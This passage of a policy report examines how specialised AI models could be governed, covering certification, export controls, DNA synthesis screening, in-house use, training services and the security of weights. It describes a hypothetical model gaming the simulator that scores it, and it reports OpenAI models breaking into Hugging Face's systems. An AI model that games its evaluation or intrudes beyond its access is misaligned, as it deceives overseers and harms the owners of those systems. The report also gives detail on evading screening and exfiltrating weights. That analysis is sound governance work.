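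The authority could miss even unintended flaws in a design. Regulators choose tests partly based on how earlier parts failed, and a model might propose a shape that fails in a new way. The company might also use the same simulator to reward the model during training and to calculate the stresses reported in the company's application. If the model learned to exploit an error in the simulator, the calculations would repeat that error. A physical test could expose the error only if it reproduced the right conditions. An authority therefore has good reason to ask whether AI produced a design and which software scored it, even if the authority never examines the model.

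A model that runs on the aircraft would get more attention because it is part of the product. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but aviation authorities still approve the components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to these changes, describes a similar but larger shift for machinery, with the Commission required to write the AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Neither change covers a model that only helps engineers with designs.

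### Controls on end use

Export law mostly depends on lists of sensitive items, which may not include a specialised model or the data behind it. End-use controls fill part of this gap by covering unlisted items that a buyer intends for certain purposes. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs permission if the authorities warn it that an item may be for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. The same applies to some military uses in countries under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it.

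American law has similar controls and also restricts what US citizens may do to support foreign weapons programmes. An American engineer who adapted a model for a foreign nerve-agent programme could break these rules even if all the data and computers were abroad.

Controls on use suit specialised models because they apply regardless of a model's compute or generality. Their weakness is that exporters often don't know what a buyer intends. A weapons programme could pose as a pesticide company, and nothing visible changes when someone starts using a chemistry model for another purpose. US export rules also generally exclude published software. A company that posts a model's weights for anyone to download may never learn who uses them.

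### Weapons bans and legal reviews

The treaties banning biological and chemical weapons also depend mainly on purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and producing biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, even if it appears on none of the treaty's lists. A new nerve agent designed with a model would therefore need no new ban. Because both treaties ban development, someone who used a model to design such a weapon might break the domestic laws that implement them before making anything.

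Violations of weapons treaties are much harder to find than to define. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, but its inspectors mainly check declared plants and chemicals, and they would learn little about a model on a researcher's laptop. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Missiles, armed drones and cyberweapons are not subject to a comparable worldwide ban.

For those weapons, the most relevant international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For a drone that recognises targets, reviewers might ask whether it can distinguish a tank from an ambulance in smoke or at an unusual angle. Test conditions matter because performance can vary with them. The Zhousidun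 ship detector, for example, did far worse on computer-generated views than on photographs.

These reviews are difficult when a model is retrained often, as Ukraine's target detectors are. Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon can change before it needs a new review. A state could set limits in advance and rerun a fixed set of tests after each update. This would be quicker than a full legal review but could miss new kinds of error.

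States also review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results. The United States has not joined the protocol, although its military reviews weapons under its own policy. A missile's review might not cover the training data or other abilities of a model that helped engineers design it, because the model is not the weapon under review.

### DNA synthesis screening

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the best-developed control on a physical step. A biological model produces a sequence of letters, which someone has to turn into a molecule before it can have any physical effect. Laboratories usually order the DNA from a company, though some make it on site with benchtop machines.

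Companies that screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids compare each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, also recommends checking that customers are legitimate and keeping records of sensitive transfers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private efforts to prevent misuse began after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and that voluntary screening software followed in the mid-2000s.

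In the United States, screening is becoming compulsory for orders from some buyers but not for the whole market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 for recipients of federal life sciences funding. Recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with software verified by the standards agency NIST. They must also confirm who their customers are, report any order the software flags and keep their records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

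The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A recipient that breaks it can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. But a drug company that takes no federal money can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. This is a serious gap for specialised models, because such companies hold much of the private data that might make a biological model unusually capable.

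*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, quotes biosecurity experts who generally welcomed the policy but noted other weaknesses. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford worried that NIST has much to do in little time without assured funding.

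Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the rest of the US market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by researchers, security experts and former White House officials, called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping.

Britain and the EU appear to have had no general screening requirement in force in late 2026. The British government published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act in December 2025, but the Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers will want access to the US market.

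Screeners have already had to update their software because of AI. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that existing tools did not reliably recognise some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Before publishing, they worked with the tools' makers on fixes, after which the tools flagged about 97% of the designs most likely to keep working, according to computer predictions. Nobody made the proteins, so the study did not establish how many were dangerous, but it showed that screeners have to keep testing their software against new models. Under the US policy, NIST will run such tests and maintain the list of sequences of concern.

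Model developers could help screeners by marking the designs their models produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. Screeners could then give marked orders extra attention. But a watermark helps only if the developer adds it, and someone who trains a private model for a harmful purpose would not add one.

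Even meeting the campaign's targets would leave gaps in screening. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to suppliers that screen, an order sent to a random supplier would be screened effectively about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A malicious buyer would seek out lax suppliers, so the plan also calls for keeping buyers unsure which suppliers those are.

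### Engineering hazards with a step that officials can watch

Some engineering hazards have a physical step that is even harder to avoid than ordering DNA, while others have none.

| Hazard | Step that someone could watch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium | A state may hide a site or refuse inspections |
| Chemical weapons | Buying certain ingredients | Many have ordinary industrial uses |
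| Long-range missiles | Special materials, precise machine tools, engine and flight tests | Some states can make what they need |
| Advanced chips | Manufacture at one of a few plants | The plant may not know a chip's final use |
| Small guided drones | Buying motors, cameras and small computers | Millions of harmless products use the same parts |
| Software exploits | None | Everything happens on computers |

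Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for controlling materials instead of models. A model might improve a weapon's design, but it can't produce the uranium, and international inspectors already track nuclear material in most countries. Controlling parts would achieve very little for small drones, because the parts are cheap and easy to replace with other consumer electronics.

DNA screening would be hard to copy for other products, such as machine tools. A DNA supplier receives the exact sequence the customer wants. The seller of a precise milling machine learns only who the buyer is and what the buyer claims to need, and the buyer may use the machine for twenty years. Regulators could require the machine to check each job, as the new US policy does for benchtop DNA machines, but it would have to recognise missile parts by their shape, and many such shapes also have civilian uses. Checking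 buyers and locations would probably work better, and some machine tools already lock themselves if moved.

Specialised models might also make some physical steps less visible. Satellites can often detect rocket engine tests, but a state with a good model trained on earlier test results might need fewer of them. Nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. After the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, its laboratories maintained their weapons partly by using simulations checked against records from more than 1,000 earlier tests, but they also had experienced designers and existing weapons to examine. There is no public evidence that a specialised model has let a less experienced state skip tests of a new missile, but governments that rely on watching test sites should take the possibility seriously.

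Controls on physical steps don't stop software exploits, because a model can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and help run the attack without anyone buying a restricted material. Defenders can fix flaws, watch their networks and design industrial plants so that a mechanical valve still opens if hackers take over the controls. But these measures depend on thousands of separate owners acting in time. The case for controlling access to the model is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for nuclear weapons, provided the model gives attackers something they can't get from public models.

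## Controls on developers, in-house use and training services

Nobody can control access to a dangerous model without knowing it exists. Authorities might learn of a model used only inside a company if the law required the company to report in-house use, or if the company already had duties because of its size or the data it holds. A commercial service that helped train the model might also notice a problem.

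### When the EU Act covers a model nobody sells

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed role. In a September 2026 Lawfare analysis, Andrš uses this case to argue that the EU's AI Act may cover a model that its developer has never released.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, even if only for its own use. If the company builds its own general-purpose model into that system, recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market, so the duties on general-purpose models also apply.

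The same recital, as given by Mishcon de Reya, exempts a company from the duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The exception doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers in-house models. The article on the Act's scope mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but not putting them into service, which could mean that in-house models are exempt. Pistillo argues that this reading would distort enforcement, because the Act would cover a company's weaker in-house systems and exempt its most capable ones.

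A company might also claim the exemption for scientific research. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals law, REACH, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from product research, such as scaling up a process in a pilot plant. By analogy, a model that only explores reactions in a laboratory might be exempt, while one that improves a factory's production would not. Scientific research is broader under EU data protection law and includes technological development and privately funded work, so a court that followed that law would exempt more industrial models.

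The chipmaker from earlier sections would not need any of these exemptions. In-house use matters only if the company is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the chipmaker added too little compute to become one. A model trained from scratch on airflow data would probably not count as general-purpose either. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs use in-house, as a model outside that category. Software built around such a model is still an AI system under the Act, but the Act imposes few duties unless its use is high-risk.

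By contrast, if the technology company that pretrained its own 92-billion-parameter coding model has developers in the EU who use the model to write its products, the company would struggle to call that use inessential.

Even for covered models, the Commission's AI Office has to know which companies to ask. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

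### What California requires

California's SB 53 covers in-house use more directly, requiring a large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule (Mayer Brown, 2025). The developer's published safety framework must also explain how it governs internal use and secures the weights of unreleased models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

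Legislators amended the bill to keep the summaries from the public, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Contractors may be among the few people who see an in-house model in use, so removing their protections makes such models a little harder to discover.

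Neither the summaries nor the framework would normally cover a small specialised model. Nvidia's revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold, but training its ChipNeMo model took less than 1% of the compute that defines a frontier model. Even a developer that already reports to California would not have to mention a small, separately trained chemistry model, because the reporting duty covers only its frontier models.

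### Rules that attach to companies

In a 2025 proposal for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying frontier rules to companies instead of models. A company might be covered once its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

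They think a model's training compute is becoming a worse guide to its abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in a bill California was then considering. Compute is also getting harder to count, since a law would have to specify, for instance, whether the total includes failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic data. Rules for companies could also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as employees sabotaging safety systems.

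Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces, from their proposal. They don't argue that these systems need no rules.

An industrial firm would rarely spend enough to be covered by the $1 billion research spending test in Anthropic's proposed federal framework. Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million over two years on its legal model, or $20 million a year, which is a fiftieth of that threshold. A threshold of $20 million would cover Thomson Reuters, but also many other businesses with no hazardous data.

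A better trigger for controls on industry would be the data a company holds. American manufacturers of items on the US Munitions List must already register with the State Department, even if they export nothing, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must also register with the government. A legislature could require these organisations to record every model they train on technical data about those items or pathogens, including who uses it and where its weights are stored. This requirement would apply without anyone having to measure compute or prove that a model was general-purpose.

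Such a rule could also cover a company that rents a frontier model and connects it to a specialised one, a combination that rules for large AI developers might not cover. But it would not cover a start-up that bought sensitive data without making any listed product. It would be hard to extend to drug companies' toxicity records, which don't belong to any single listed item. The registers contain thousands of organisations, so the government could impose only light duties on each unless it hired many more inspectors.

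### Mistral Forge and Amazon Nova Forge

A training service trains or adapts a model on a customer's own data. Such services could be a way to find unregistered specialised models, because their staff or software may be involved before a model is finished. Mistral launched one such service, Forge, in March 2026. VentureBeat reports that Forge covers pretraining on internal records, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using methods Mistral developed for its own models.

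The customers include ASML, the European Space Agency and two Singaporean government bodies, the defence laboratory DSO and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency. The telecoms company Ericsson uses a customised model to translate old code written in an internal language. Mistral says engineers need six months of training to do this work by hand. If the model works as described, it replaces some scarce expertise, but neither Mistral nor Ericsson has published test results.

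Customers can train on Mistral's computers or their own. If they use their own, Mistral charges for the software but not for compute, and can supply scientists to work alongside the customer's staff. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat that in this arrangement "we don't see anything" of the data.

On its *Forge* page, Mistral AI advertises uses in industrial engineering and cybersecurity, and promises to keep customers' data strictly isolated. The page doesn't mention any checks on customers or prohibited purposes. Such terms may appear in the contracts, which are private.

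Amazon's Nova Forge, introduced in December 2025, lets customers start from partly trained versions of Amazon's Nova models and mix their records with Amazon's training data. Mixing the data helps limit catastrophic forgetting. Early customers included Reddit, Sony and the drug-discovery company Nimbus Therapeutics. Training takes place in Amazon's cloud, where general terms forbid illegal and harmful uses. Amazon's policy for AI services also forbids using them to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control. This restriction would not necessarily rule out a model that helps engineers design a weapon.

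Terms of use do little if nobody checks that customers follow them. Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the European Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems discuss the limits of relying on such terms alone.

EU law gives Mistral some duties even when a model runs on a customer's premises. According to Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure. Mistral must therefore document the base model it supplies to ASML, but it does not have to tell the AI Office what ASML trains the model to do.

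### What customer checks could detect

The value of customer checks depends on where training happens and who does the work.

| Arrangement | What the service could learn about the data | What it could learn about the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Training in the service's cloud | A great deal, if the contract allows inspection | Often how much people use it, and sometimes what they ask |
| Customer's machines, with the service's scientists | Whatever the scientists need to see | Test results and intended tasks |
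| Customer's machines, with software only | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

In all three cases, the service knows who is paying and can ask why the customer wants a model. It can check the customer's name against government sanctions lists, confirm that the company exists, and check whether the stated purpose fits its business. These checks would catch careless buyers and some front companies, but probably not a weapons programme with a convincing cover story.

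The service could also have its software report how much computing the customer uses, even on the customer's own machines. This would reveal the size of a project but not its subject. Training ChipNeMo would have taken about the same processor time if Nvidia had used an equal amount of text on an unrelated subject.

Alternatively, the software could scan the data locally and send the service only a warning. This would work better for biological sequences than for missile test logs, which are harder to recognise. A dishonest customer could also remove export markings before the scan or try to disable the scanner.

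The scientists might notice problems that the software doesn't detect, because they help choose the data and design the tests that score a model's answers. A chemist working on a drug model would probably notice if the customer wanted to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. A legislature could require the service to report such a request and protect the scientist from dismissal for raising it.

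Customer checks at training services would work best against groups that have data but lack expertise. Nvidia, Cisco and C3 AI trained models with their own staff, so these checks would have missed all three. Mistral is testing AI agents that start training experiments by themselves. As agents take over more of the work, fewer people will be able to notice a suspicious project.

### Managed access to biological tools

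Some biosecurity experts want developers to control who can use a finished model. Under managed access, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and gives approved users access through an online service. The developer can then record requests, block some of them and prevent users from training the model further. EvolutionaryScale can do this for the two larger versions of ESM3 but not for the smallest, whose weights are public. OpenAI limits GPT-Rosalind to approved users.

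*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), written for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, acknowledges these advantages but concludes that managed access is probably not the best approach for current tools. Security experts haven't specified which threats developers should guard against, so it is unclear which tools need restrictions or who should get access. Running a controlled service would also cost more than most academic groups can afford, and would make it harder for other scientists to improve the tools.

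Many developers of protein design tools argue that a design is harmless until someone makes the molecule, and that finding one that works takes extensive laboratory testing. Rivera replies that better models may soon need much less testing, and that stopping a threat at the design stage is more effective than waiting for physical harm. Rivera suggests preparing now for more capable models. US national laboratories could host the riskiest ones and give different users different levels of access, which would spare universities much of the cost.

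The cost is less of an obstacle for industrial companies, which already run secure networks and know who their staff are. The chipmaker could restrict its model to certain projects and log every question at little extra expense. But while managed access protects a model from outsiders and some employees, it doesn't stop the company itself from misusing it. It also makes the model harder for regulators to examine, unless they are approved users.

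### Protecting stored weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can ignore these access controls. The EU and California both impose a duty on some developers to prevent theft, and the European Commission says the EU's duty extends to a model's physical infrastructure. Neither duty applies to most specialised models.

In 2024, RAND researchers proposed five levels of security for frontier model weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. A company could use the same levels for a specialised model, but it would have to choose one based on what the weights reveal, because a model that cost $1,000 to train might contain the results of missile tests that cost billions.

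Some protections for large models work poorly for small ones. Suppose a company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold its weights to one megabyte per second. At two bytes per parameter, a thief would need about 23 days to copy a trillion-parameter model. ChipNeMo's largest version would take 39 hours, the chipmaker's 13-billion-parameter model about seven hours, and a drone's target detector less than two minutes. Staff might notice an unusual transfer that lasted three weeks, but they would have much less time to stop the shorter transfers.

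A simple rule would be to protect a model at least as well as the most sensitive records it was trained on. American defence contractors must already meet security requirements for certain unclassified government information. Extending these requirements to model weights would give contractors a familiar standard and avoid the unresolved question of whether weights legally count as technical data. The requirements would not protect a model installed on a drone that crashes in enemy territory.

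### Four possible duties compared

Governments could combine these ideas in several ways. The table compares four duties that they could place on companies or training services.

| Duty | What it could reveal | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which companies have trained models on listed data, and for what purpose | Companies that don't register, and abilities nobody has tested | Keeping records current, and protecting a register that would interest spies |
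| Incident reporting | Accidents, thefts and misuse that someone has noticed | Undetected theft, and harm the company intends | Little until something goes wrong |
| Customer checks | Suspicious buyers and requests | Projects that don't use a training service | Delays for honest customers |
| Audit under confidentiality | How a model was trained, what it can do and who uses it | Records the company hides, and abilities the auditors don't test | Scarce experts and the risk of leaks |

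Registering models takes much less work than auditing them. Suppose 2,000 companies each have three models trained on listed data, and each entry takes two hours to prepare. Registering all 6,000 models would take 12,000 hours, or about seven people working for a year. If two specialists spent four weeks auditing each model, the audits would take more than 1,000 people a year. Auditing 2% of the models would take about 21 people. These numbers are invented, but a gap this large would be a reason for regulators to use a register to choose a small number of models for audit. They could choose them by the sensitivity of the training data.

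The EU AI Act already requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the system's provider and to the authorities (CERRE, *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, 2025). OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. California legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm.

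That approach would suit specialised models poorly, because a stolen chemistry model might cause no visible harm for years, and a report made then would come too late. A useful rule would require companies to report the theft itself, as well as serious near misses, such as a plant controller giving a dangerous instruction before an operator stopped it. Companies will be reluctant to report if the details become public. One way to handle this is a confidential channel like the one California's law provides for risk summaries, according to the text published by Sidley Austin.

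Audits would reveal the most, but companies have good reasons to resist them. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial precedent. It lets one member state demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, but the inspected site may protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. An AI auditor would need access to the computers, so the company could instead let cleared auditors work on its premises, run tests on an isolated machine and take away only their findings.

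Records kept by training software could help an auditor check whether a company had trained a model on data it did not declare. Mistral advertises that Forge tracks versions of models, datasets and training runs, so that customers can trace what changed and why. However, the audited company controls these records, so the auditor would also need to question employees and compare the records with computing bills.

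The four duties would add little oversight of models that a defence agency trains for itself. Its suppliers might have to register and report, but the agency would probably claim an exemption on security grounds. Legislators or inspectors with security clearance could audit the models, though the public might never learn what they found.
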